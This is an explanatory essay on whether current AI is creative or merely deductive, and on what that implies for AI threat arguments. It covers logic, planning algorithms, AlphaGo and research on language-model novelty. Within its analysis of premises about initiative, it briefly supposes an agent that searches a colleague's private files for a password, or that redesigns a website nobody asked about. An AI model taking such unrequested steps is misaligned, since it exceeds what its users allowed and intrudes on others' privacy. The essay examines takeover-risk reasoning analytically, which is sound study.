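# Whether current AI is creative or only deductive, and why it matters for planning

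## The claim and the terms it depends on

People have asked since the beginnings of artificial intelligence (AI) whether a computer can be creative or can only work out what follows from the material people give it. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) notes in *Computer Models of Creativity* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, often remembered as the birth of the field, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. A system that only works out what follows from its material seems unlikely to devise a scheme against people who are trying to stop it, so people who doubt that AI is creative may also think it less dangerous.

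David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, discussed AI's limits in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the chief scientific officer of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. "AI can't create something new," he said. It might arrive at "new implications", but only from knowledge that people had already put in. He said that a program can report a cancer and point to what it detected in the X-ray, but that no program so far can suspect a new disease and explain how it develops, as a doctor might. When the interviewer objected that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch said he thought programs do this by matching the properties of chemicals with those of cells or bacteria, and that the result is not really explanatory knowledge.

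He made two other remarks in the same conversation that are relevant to the danger of AI. He said that AI has to obey its program, whereas humans "are fundamentally disobedient". He also did not think the risks were apocalyptic, and compared them to those of the steam locomotive, which killed a Member of Parliament at its first public demonstration because people were not used to anything so fast.

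Deutsch was talking about existing systems and did not claim that no machine could ever create. He distinguished AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that could answer questions nobody knew to ask, and called the two almost opposites. The AI he had in mind diagnosed diseases, played chess and ran factories. The interview appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so even if his verdict was right about chess programs, it needs checking against later systems.

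### The argument in five steps

Deutsch does not join these remarks into one argument. With the missing steps filled in, they yield the following:

1. Current AI only derives consequences or recombines patterns it has learned.
2. A system that does only this cannot produce new plans.
3. A system that does only this cannot set goals of its own either.
4. To threaten people who resist, a system needs new plans and has to pursue them on its own initiative.
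5. So current AI is no serious threat in its own right.

This argument is a reconstruction. Deutsch asserts something close to premise 1, but the reason he gives for calm is that every new technology is risky at first and people can supervise it until it matures.

Premise 4 requires both new plans and initiative, so a system that lacks either one falls short. Showing that recombination can yield new plans is therefore not enough to refute the argument. If premise 3 stands, such a system could plan brilliantly but would still lack initiative. A critic has to overturn premise 1, premise 4, or both premises 2 and 3.

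The conclusion is also narrower than it looks. The phrase "in its own right" excludes cases where a person uses AI to carry out their own harmful plan, and "people who resist" excludes accidents like the locomotive's, which require no plan.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The vocabulary for premise 1 comes from logic. Before about 1865 logicians usually divided arguments into deductive and inductive ones. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) then split off a third kind, abduction, which he also called hypothesis. His illustration, which Peirce gives in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), uses a bag of white beans:

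| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Every row contains the same three sentences in different places. Peirce reached the two newer patterns by swapping sentences in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*. Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and the swap removes that certainty. Induction goes from observed cases to a general pattern, and it can fail because there may be a black bean at the bottom of the bag. Abduction goes from a puzzling fact (white beans on the table)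 to a hypothesis that would explain it, and it can fail because the beans may have come from the kitchen.

Philosophers call abduction selective when the reasoner picks an explanation from a list of candidates, and creative when the reasoner has to invent one. Peirce's example is selective, because the bag is already in view and the reasoner only has to decide whether the beans came from it. Deutsch's two medical cases include one of each kind. A program that identifies a tumour on an X-ray selects from known diseases, while a doctor who suspects an unknown disease has to invent a new hypothesis.

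### How a language model works, and how it becomes an agent

Most of the current dispute concerns language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of text. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and a very large collection of writing. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Over a vast number of these adjustments, the network picks up regularities of spelling, grammar, fact and argument, because they all help it predict text. Developers then usually add a stage of training by reward, in which the model writes whole answers, people or automatic tests score them, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the model produces these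 answers itself, training can reward answers that no human has written before.

Such a model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of commands, such as searching the web, opening a file or running code. Whenever the model's output contains one of these commands, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text so far, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches some limit. The numbers inside the model need not change for this, but the text it produces can now delete a file or send a message.

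### Two meanings of "only deductive"

The claim that AI is "only deductive" can mean two things. The strict meaning is that the premises entail whatever the system produces, as the sentence about the bag entails that the handful is white. The loose meaning is that whatever the system produces was in some way already in the training data. Deutsch seems to make the strict claim when he talks about "new implications" and the loose one when he talks about knowledge that people have put in.

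The strict claim that AI is only deductive is true of some programs, such as those that derive theorems from axioms, but not of language models. A language model learns general patterns from observed cases during training, which is induction. Its outputs also do not follow from its inputs with logical necessity, since it can start from true statements in a prompt and write a false conclusion.

Applying a learned pattern to a new case is not deduction in the strict sense, which requires the premises to guarantee the conclusion. A defender of the strict claim might answer that the induction ends when training ends, and that the model afterwards only applies what it learned. This answer has some support in Peirce, who allowed what he called statistical deduction, in which someone who knows that 90 percent of the beans in a bag are white concludes that 90 percent of a random handful will be white.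 But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this is not a necessary inference either.

Another answer is that a computer is a machine, so its numbers, its input and any random draws determine what it prints. That is true but irrelevant, because the content of the printed sentence often still doesn't follow from the content of the prompt.

Boden answered an older version of this objection, that computers can do only what the program tells them to do. She agreed that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but said that if programmers could spell out the results in advance, there would be no bugs. One of her examples is AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen, who called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. Cohen was judging his own program, but her other example has a more objective result. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel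 wrote a program that learned to beat him at checkers.

The loose claim survives all this, and it is the one a sceptic about language models should hold. It says that models recombine, which means they produce outputs by joining or varying elements already present in the training data. But "already present" is a broad condition, since even the words of an unwritten novel are already in the dictionary. People recombine too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes people as generating ideas by searching memory and recombining what they find, then evaluating the result. If that is right, premise 1 depends mostly on the word "only".

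### What counts as new

Premise 2 depends on what "new" means. Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition of creativity, set out by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger in 2012, which says that a creative product is both original and effective. Originality alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters can be original. Kant had already observed that there can be "original nonsense", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden also requires surprise, describing creative ideas or artefacts as "new, surprising, and valuable".

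The word "valuable" is awkward when the product may be a plan to hurt someone. Philosophers have debated this problem using cases of inventive murder and torture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several responses. Paisley Livingston requires only that the product be effective as a means to its intended end, whatever the end is worth. Berys Gaut requires that it be good of its kind, so a device can be good as a method of torture without being good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the requirement of value altogether. Livingston's version is the useful one for the argument about threats, because a fraud that works is a problem for its victims whether or not anyone admires it.

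An idea that is new to history is also new to the person who produces it, but an idea can be new to a person without being new to history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had already used the image, but it is new to her, and unless someone led her to it, she had to do the imaginative work herself. For machines, the corresponding distinction is between an idea that is new to the system and one that is new to history. This distinction matters a good deal to premise 2, because a burglar needs a plan that gets him into this house tonight, whether or not another burglar has thought of it before.

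Boden also sorts creativity by the way the idea comes about:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system is an instance.
- **Exploratory creativity** searches within a set of rules and finds something the rules always allowed. When Dickens piled seven adjectives in front of the noun "sinner" to describe Scrooge, he was exploring English grammar.
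- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules. If organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Friedrich August Kekulé proposed that it is one, and so opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

When Deutsch contrasts AI with physicists, who discover "the concepts behind the unknown", he seems to have in mind something like Kekulé's ring. That is reasonable to care about, but it is a very high standard. According to Boden, the vast majority of what even historically original artists and scientists do is exploratory, and Mozart, like Crick and Watson, spent most of his time exploring spaces that rare moments of transformation had opened. She adds that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Someone who defends premise 2 by pointing out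 that AI has made no discovery like Kekulé's therefore also needs to show that planning against people who resist requires creativity of this rank, since human plotters seem to manage without it.

Some scholars argue that no output, by itself, would make a machine creative. Runco (2025), in *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"*, accepts that AI might produce original and effective things and concludes that the standard definition of creativity is too liberal. He argues that human creators express a self, make deliberate choices, act from intrinsic motivation and find their own problems, whereas AI produces hypotheses only when prompted. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, also finds novel and useful outputs insufficient. He argues that a creative machine must identify what is wrong in a situation, intervene, observe the consequences and revise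 its view of the problem.

Runco compares AI to a submarine, which he thinks moves through the water without swimming because it makes no choices. He may be right, and the distinction matters to a psychologist who wants to know how people create or to teach them to do it better. But it does not support premise 2, which is about whether a system can produce a plan that works, because a plan can work even if the system that produced it made no choices. Runco's point gives more support to premise 3, because finding a problem that nobody posed is close to what initiative means.

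### Plans, search and initiative

The remaining terms concern action. To illustrate them, suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program that keeps crashing.

A plan is a sequence of actions chosen because it is expected to reach a goal. Here the plan might be to read the error message, find the faulty function, rewrite it and run the program again. If the agent writes five versions of the function and keeps the one that runs, it is using search, which means generating candidate steps or ideas and keeping those that score well. Search needs a checker, a procedure that separates good candidates from bad. In this job the checker is a test suite, a set of automatic checks the program must pass. In mathematics it can be a proof assistant, a program that verifies every line of a proof. Much of the search's success depends on the checker. Boden remarked that a computer can make novel combinations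 "until kingdom come", and that the hard part is generating and pruning them so that many are worth having.

A subgoal is a goal adopted only because it serves another goal. If the tests will not run without a password, getting the password becomes a subgoal of the repair. Initiative means starting on a goal, or taking a step, that nobody asked for. An agent that finished the repair and then, unasked, began to redesign the company's website would show initiative in the fullest sense, since the new goal came from no one else. An agent that searched a colleague's private files for the missing password would also be taking a step that nobody asked for, but in service of a goal the company had set.

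Premise 3 could be about either case. It is far more plausible about the website than about the password, and premise 4 may require only the password.

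## Whether deduction can produce a new plan

Language models are not deductive in the strict sense, but theorem provers are, and so were some of the earliest planning programs. Everything a deductive program produces follows from what its programmers gave it. If premise 2 is true of any machines, it should be true of these programs.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow an analysis but could not anticipate any truth, and that its purpose was to help people use what they already knew. Deutsch made almost the same point 179 years later in his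 remark about "new implications".

Lovelace herself wrote that people could make up laws for a series of numbers, set the engine to work on them, and get results they might not otherwise have thought of obtaining. She dismissed the idea as a philosophical amusement.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) took up Lovelace's objection in the paper that introduced the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. He pointed out that lacking evidence that machines could originate anything, as Lovelace did, is different from having evidence that they could not. He answered the claim that a machine never does anything "really new" by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work did not simply grow out of what he had been taught. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they surprised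 him all the time, mostly because he was careless in calculating what they would do.

That last reply is weak as it stands, because a careless person's surprise is evidence about the person. Turing expected this objection and answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the source is a man, a book or a machine. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves any credit.

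Turing has a better explanation for why people think machines cannot surprise us. He wrote that they assume a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. This assumption is false, and it leads people to see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

For example, the rules of arithmetic determine that 8,051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97, but most people who know the rules would still have to work to find those two numbers. A common form of encryption relies on this difficulty, using numbers hundreds of digits long. The public number logically determines its secret prime factors, and an attacker who managed to deduce them could read other people's messages.

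The fact that a program is deterministic does not support the objection either, because its output can still be hard to predict. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that returned a number for any sixteen-figure number it was given. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

### How a deduction can tell anyone anything

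Turing's point faces an old problem in the philosophy of logic. If a valid argument's premises already contain its conclusion, it is hard to see how drawing the conclusion could teach anyone anything.

The problem becomes clearer when we measure information. On the standard account, a statement carries more information the more possibilities it rules out, so an improbable statement carries more than a probable one. A statement P with probability Pr(P) carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits.

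Suppose a lost key is equally likely to be in the drawer, under the mat, in the car or in a coat. The premise "it is in the drawer or under the mat" has probability 1/2 and carries one bit of information. Adding "it is not in the drawer" leaves only the mat, which has probability 1/4, so the two premises together carry two bits. The conclusion, "it is under the mat", also carries two bits, so the deduction has added no information.

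This happens with every valid deduction. An argument is valid when its conclusion is true in every possible case where its premises are true, so the conclusion cannot rule out any case that the premises leave open. In 1973 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes his remark that any clever freshman could raise the problem by asking what point logic and mathematics would have if deduction gave us no new information.

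In one older answer, Carl Hempel held that the Pythagorean theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates of geometry, although it may be "psychologically new" to someone who had not seen that the postulates implied it. Hempel meant to play down what deduction can do, but his point gives considerable support to anyone worried that deduction can produce new plans. "Psychologically new" is close to what Boden means by an idea that is new to the person who has it, and a burglar planning a break-in needs only an idea that is new in this sense.

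Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the problem came from bad notation. He held that in a good notation, people could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. For statements built with "and", "or" and "not", a truth table does this. It lists every combination of true and false, and the reader checks that the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are true. A table for three simple statements has eight rows, but a table for a hundred has 2¹⁰⁰, more than a million trillion trillion.

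Hintikka's own answer was to distinguish two kinds of information:

- **Depth information** is everything the premises rule out, whether or not anyone can work it out. Deduction never increases it. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can calculate it in every case.
- **Surface information** is the part that a reasoner can calculate. Deduction does increase it, when a step brings a new individual into the argument, much as a geometer draws an extra line that the problem did not mention.

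Hintikka's account makes some deductions informative, but D'Agostino and Floridi object that it does so only for a restricted set in first-order logic. For arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not", surface and depth information coincide, so every such argument is uninformative on his account, including ones that no computer could check in practice.

D'Agostino and Floridi therefore consider how much computation deduction requires. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula of this simple logic is true in every row of its truth table is an NP-hard problem. Nobody has found a fast general method for any such problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, people often cannot tell in practice whether a conclusion goes beyond its premises, and D'Agostino and Floridi find it paradoxical to call such a conclusion uninformative.

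They attribute much of the effort to what they call virtual information, which the premises do not contain but a reasoner has to suppose temporarily. For example, a burglar knows that the guard is at either the front or the back. He also knows that if the guard is at the front, the side door is unwatched, and that if the guard is at the back, the side door is also unwatched. It follows that the side door is unwatched, but the burglar cannot tell from the premises where the guard is. He has to suppose that the guard is at the front, draw the conclusion, then drop that supposition and do the same for the back. On this account, only inferences that need no such suppositions are truly uninformative. When suppositions nest inside one another, the inference is deeper and takes more effort to find.

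*Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, a 2013 paper on Floridi's views, adds that as real reasoners gain computing resources, they can come ever closer to an ideal reasoner that sees every consequence of its premises.

The burglar now knows that the side door was unwatched, which he did not know before. Someone could still insist that he has done some work and gained no information, but the argument about threats doesn't depend on whether that is right.

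### Planning as a proof

If a reasoner can learn something by deduction, it can learn what to do that way. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, extended a method of automatic proof so that it could construct an object meeting a given condition instead of only answering yes or no. When the object is a situation in which some goal holds, the construction amounts to a plan. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green used a program called QA3 to solve several puzzles this way, including the monkey and bananas, where the monkey has to push a box under the bananas and climb on it to reach them.

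A smaller example comes from the textbook authors Brachman and Levesque (2005). An object, B, is on a table and someone wants it on the floor. The program has these facts:

- Dropping a thing puts it on the floor.
- Only someone who is holding a thing can drop it.
- Picking a thing up results in holding it.
- Picking a thing up is always possible.

The program has to prove that a situation exists in which B is on the floor, and that a series of possible actions leads there. The proof can work backwards. B would be on the floor after a drop, a drop requires holding B, holding B results from picking it up, and picking it up is possible at the start. The situation that the proof constructs is

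do(drop(B), do(pickup(B), S₀))

where S₀ is the starting situation. Read from the inside out, it says to pick B up and then drop it. Nobody gave the program this sequence. Each fact described a single action, and the proof put them in order.

Green's approach also required statements of what each action leaves unchanged, because these facts don't follow from logic alone. For example, the program needed a statement that picking up B leaves the table standing and the walls the same colour. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, of the Stanford Research Institute, where Green had also worked, avoided most of these statements with a planner called STRIPS, which treated anything not mentioned in an action's description as unchanged.

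A STRIPS action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which list what becomes true and what stops being true. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold just before it happens and the goal holds at the end. The action descriptions and the starting state logically guarantee that the sequence reaches the goal.

### Three blocks

An obvious way of planning can fail even on tiny problems. The best-known example is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s.

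Three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A and B by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only kind of action moves a single block to the table or onto another block. Its preconditions are that nothing is on the block being moved or on the block receiving it. The table always has room.

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a natural approach is to achieve one and then the other.

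Suppose the planner starts with the subgoal of putting A on B. C is in the way, so it moves C to the table and then puts A on B. It then needs to put B on C, but it can't move B without first taking A off, which undoes the first subgoal.

Starting with B on C does no better. Nothing is on top of B or C, so the planner can put B on C in one move. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. To free A, the planner has to take B off C again.

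Reasoning about both subgoals together gives the answer. A starts on the table and must end up on B, but it cannot move until C, which is on top of it, has moved. B must move onto C before A is placed on B, because a block with something on it cannot move. B must also move after C does, because otherwise B would be on top of C when C had to move. The order is therefore C, B, A. C has to go on the table, because putting it on B would stop B from moving.

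| Move | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | Nothing is on C | All three blocks are on the table |
| B onto C | Nothing is on B or C | B is on C, and A is on the table |
| A onto B | Nothing is on A or B | A is on B, and B is on C |

The argument also proves that no shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move at least once.

The plan contains only moves that the planner had already found. The first subgoal required moving C to the table and A onto B, and the second required moving B onto C. The solution puts the second subgoal's move between the first subgoal's two. A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next never tries that order, even though it has found every move.

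### How quickly the possibilities grow

A child can solve the three-block puzzle, so it may not look like much of a discovery. But the number of arrangements grows very quickly. Three blocks can stand in 13 ways: one with all of them on the table, six with one pair stacked, and six with all three in a tower. In general, the number of arrangements of n blocks in k towers is

(n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1)

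where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from n − 1. Adding this up for every k from 1 to n gives the total. For ten blocks it is 58,941,091. For twenty it is about 3.3 × 10²⁰, and a computer that examined a billion arrangements a second would need roughly ten thousand years to go through them all.

These numbers make stacking blocks look harder than it is. A planner can always take every tower apart and build the new ones from the bottom up, which never takes more than two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is the hard part. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that this is NP-hard, so it belongs with the logic problems that D'Agostino and Floridi discuss.

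Lovelace's phrase "whatever we know how to order it to perform" is no longer reassuring when we order a machine to search for a plan, because the programmer need not know what plan the search will find. In a sense the programmer has put the plan in, since the rules and the starting position entail it. But a public key determines its secret key in the same sense, and people who have the public key still don't know the secret one.

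### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known surprise from a search program came in Go, a board game with more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players usually prefer the third or fourth. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

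DeepMind had trained one network to predict the next move in a large collection of human games. David Silver, who led the research, said this network put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. If AlphaGo had followed only this network, it would almost certainly have played a different move.

AlphaGo used the network only to guide a search. It looked ahead through possible continuations, and in the version that DeepMind described in January 2016 it decided which move to examine next by giving each one a score:

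Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the human-trained network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has examined moves from the current position, n is the number of times it has tried this particular move, and c is a constant. Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far. A move with a tiny P starts with a tiny bonus, but the bonus grows as the search examines other moves, so the search may eventually try even an unlikely move. After that, Q matters more and more, and the search keeps returning to the move if the results are good. AlphaGo played the move it had examined most often.

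Q came partly from very fast simulated games and partly from a second network, which estimated the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind had trained that network on games that AlphaGo played against itself, so its estimates could depart from human habits. Move 37 looked unlikely based on human experience, but the search eventually selected it because the positions that followed scored well.

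AlphaGo won the game, but one win doesn't prove that this move was responsible. Two games later, Lee played a move that the program had rated similarly unlikely, and AlphaGo lost.

A defender of premise 2 can fairly object that AlphaGo didn't find move 37 by deduction alone. The rules of Go determine whether the move wins against perfect play, but no computer could work that out, so AlphaGo relied on estimates it had learned from examples, which is induction. The blocks puzzle is therefore a clearer counterexample, though a much less impressive one. Unlike the puzzle, AlphaGo's game required a plan against an opponent who was trying to defeat it.

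### The Lovelace Tests

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no amount of surprising behavior would show that a computer is creative. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, argue that the Turing test rewards programmers for fooling people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they call Turing's answer to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They say that computers do things nobody intended because people are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware occasionally fails, and that this doesn't mean the computer has originated anything.

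The encyclopedia entry objects that people originate something in nearly every conversation, since they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. It adds that Bringsjord and his colleagues have not shown that a computer could never do this.

A program passes their own proposed test, the Lovelace Test, if it produces an output and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how. The program must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out a hardware fluke.

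Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the program could, with enough time, explain its output. The objection also covers programs that learn, since the builder could work out what data the program needed to produce that output.

If tracing the arithmetic counts as an explanation, the objection is right and nothing passes the test. If a person must be able to follow the explanation, a large neural network may pass too easily, because its developers often cannot explain even an ordinary answer. Either way, we learn little about plans from the test. The three-move solution fails because anyone can explain where it came from, but the solution still builds the tower. A plan to rob a bank is just as dangerous if the programmer can later explain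 how the machine found it.

Riedl's replacement drops the requirement of mystery. A human evaluator names a type of artefact and a list of constraints, and the program has to produce one that satisfies them. His example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy and the girl has to save the world with help from a talking cat. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. To compare programs, evaluators add one constraint at a time until the program fails, and Riedl averages the results over many evaluators.

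Riedl concedes that the test has no pass mark, so nobody can use it to declare a machine intelligent, and that measuring how hard a set of constraints is may need further work. The test does not require the result to be beautiful, new, or better than an unskilled person could manage. For novelty, Riedl relies on evaluators to keep adding constraints until nothing ready-made fits.

This modesty helps the argument about threats, because a plan also has to meet constraints, such as getting into the building before morning without setting off the alarm. A blocks planner would do well on Riedl's test if the evaluators asked only for towers, but it would fail if they asked for a story, because it knows only about blocks. Riedl said something similar about the story generators of 2014, most of which could not pass because they needed a description of the story's world in advance. Language models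 now write such stories on request without that description.

### Fixed goals and fixed rules

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that these machines searched only within limits people had set. People gave QA3 the goal of getting the bananas to the monkey, and AlphaGo could only play Go. In Boden's terms, both explored a set of rules without changing it.

The complaint about goals belongs to premise 3, because a plan can be new whoever set its goal.

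The rules do limit a deductive planner. If the description says that blocks move one at a time, the planner will never slide a tray under the whole tower and carry it across the room. If someone has glued B to the table and the description leaves this out, the planner may correctly deduce a plan that can't be carried out. Classical planners also assume that nothing changes except through their own actions, which is a poor assumption when people resist, since a guard, for example, can change his route. Lee Sedol also resisted, but he could only make legal Go moves.

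How much this limit matters depends on what the rules allow. The rules of the blocks world allow very little, while those of a computer allow every instruction the machine will carry out. People who break into computers often use a sequence of inputs that the software accepts but whose consequences its designers overlooked. A planner with an accurate description of the software could find such a sequence without changing any rule.

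So premise 2 is false as a general claim about deduction. A system that only derives consequences can produce a plan that is new to the system and to its programmers, and nothing in the method prevents the plan from being new to history. Such a system still cannot produce a plan that depends on an action or a fact missing from its description. Programmers wrote that description by hand for the early planners.

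## Whether recombining learned patterns can produce something new

A language model learns its description of the world from an enormous amount of text, so it has far more to work with than the early planners did. But people wrote that text, and sceptics argue that a system trained on it can only rearrange ideas those people already had.

### The recombination view

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, based on how likely words are to occur together and without reference to meaning. Their main concerns were the costs of large models, biased output, and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding. They were not writing about plans, and most language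 models at the time were not trained with rewards.

The word "haphazardly" no longer fits models that write working programs. *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a white paper from Mihaela van der Schaar's lab at the University of Cambridge, offers a more careful version of the criticism. It accepts that AI models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem, but argues that without further capabilities they struggle to revise the problem itself, which Boden calls transformational creativity. It attributes this weakness to the models' training objectives and the way training optimises them.

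A companion white paper, the van der Schaar Lab's *From Phenomena to Problems*, notes that learning from labelled examples assumes someone has already chosen the right answers, and learning by reward assumes someone has already chosen the rewards and the environment. Agents generally receive their task definition too.

Suppose a training exercise asks for the fewest moves needed to carry a tower of blocks across a room, and the checker accepts only the number that follows from the rules. Sliding a tray under the tower might work better in practice, but a model gets no reward for suggesting it, so training makes such answers rarer.

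*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents, which work with tools that people chose. Even when an agent writes a new tool, that tool comes from a probabilistic model of human language. The paper concludes that agents cannot approach transformational creativity, but that this does not limit their combinational and exploratory creativity, especially in science. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, also finds these two kinds increasingly within reach and transformational creativity still elusive.

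One attempt to get around this limit, *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), separates a problem's fixed requirements from the assumptions that could change. The model proposes different assumptions, then looks for a solution under them. In the tower example, the tower has to reach the other side, but "one block at a time" is only an assumption. A critic could fairly object that this is still a search, over a larger set of rules, but Boden's line between exploring and transforming was already blurred.

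Even if van der Schaar's group is right about current systems, premise 2 does not follow. The group accepts that models can search for solutions to defined problems, and getting into a building or a bank account is a defined problem. Premise 2 requires the stronger claim that recombination cannot produce even a new solution.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

People often put that stronger claim mathematically, saying that AI only interpolates between its examples. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes three ways of going beyond a set of examples.

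A surveyor crosses unknown ground along a straight path, measuring the height as she goes. On her map, the path follows the line y = 1 from x = −3 to x = 3, and her measurements fit the formula √(x² + 1). Estimating the height at x = 1.5, between two places she measured, is interpolation and gives about 1.80. Estimating it at x = 5, further along the same line, is extrapolation and gives about 5.10. Estimating it at a point off the line, such as x = 0, y = 2, is what Ord calls hyperpolation.

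The general definitions use weighted sums of the known points, with weights that add up to 1. A new point is an interpolation if weights between 0 and 1 can produce it, and an extrapolation if it requires a weight outside that range. For example, the point at x = 5 is 4/3 of the right end of the path minus 1/3 of the left end. A new point is a hyperpolation if no weights can produce it. Every weighted sum of points on the surveyor's path has y = 1, so a point at y = 2 is a hyperpolation.

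It may seem that she can say nothing about the ground off the path. Her measurements do fit many different surfaces, including these three:

| Surface | Height on the path at x = 0, y = 1 | Height off the path at x = 0, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| √(x² + 1), which ignores y | 1 | 1 |
| √(x² + y) | 1 | 1.41 |
| √(x² + y²), a cone | 1 | 2 |

Ord argues that the cone is the natural guess because the whole surface is simpler than the slice she measured. The "1" in her formula looked arbitrary, but on the cone it is her distance from the centre line. People make the same inference when they see the curved edge of a lamp's light on a wall and picture the cone of light filling the room. The guess can be wrong, but so can interpolation and extrapolation, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points.

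Ord suggested in 2024 that weakness at hyperpolation was a big part of what limited the creativity of generative AI. He admitted this was hard to measure but pointed to an apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from such models. That evidence is out of date, because AI systems have since produced new results in mathematics.

Ord also described an exception. Some models turn a single photograph into a short video, which means predicting pixels along a dimension, time, that the photograph lacks. They can do this because developers trained them on many pairs of a still image and the video that followed, so they learned to hyperpolate photographs. A language model might learn something similar from the many written records of people rethinking a problem, although Ord does not draw that conclusion.

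A plan can be new without involving hyperpolation. A fraud that combines two known frauds might count as interpolation, but a bank may still have no defence against it.

### How next-token training can favour copying

Even combining familiar things can require planning. One example is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first because it links shoes and spies.

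*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models learn to recombine patterns into something new when they are trained to predict the next piece of text. Originality is hard to judge when a model has been trained on most of the internet, so the researchers built four small tasks in which they could check it exactly.

In the simplest task, a hidden network links each "parent" to several "children", as "sneaker" links to "shoes" and "spies". The model trains on sequences of two children followed by their shared parent, and then has to produce new ones. In a second task, it has to produce triangles from a network. In the other two, it has to produce scrambled lists of links that form a circle or a line when put in order. The score is the share of outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another.

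Next-token training gives the model no practice at choosing the parent first. When the model has to predict the parent, it has already been given both children, so it learns to look up what they have in common. It then has to learn directly which children go together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children, but about 250,000 ordered pairs of children that share a parent.

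The experiments supported this analysis. The researchers trained Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, in the usual way and also with a method that includes predicting the whole sequence at once. The model scored nearly five times as high on the sibling and triangle tasks when trained with the second method. Low scores were usually due to models repeating their training data, which roughly fits the parrot comparison.

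But Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as inefficiency, not impossibility, and they expect the gap to shrink with more data. They did not test models trained with reinforcement learning or models that write out their reasoning before answering. They argue that the sibling task becomes easy if the parent comes first. A model that writes out its reasoning can put the parent first, but they doubt this would be efficient when there are too many possibilities to write down.

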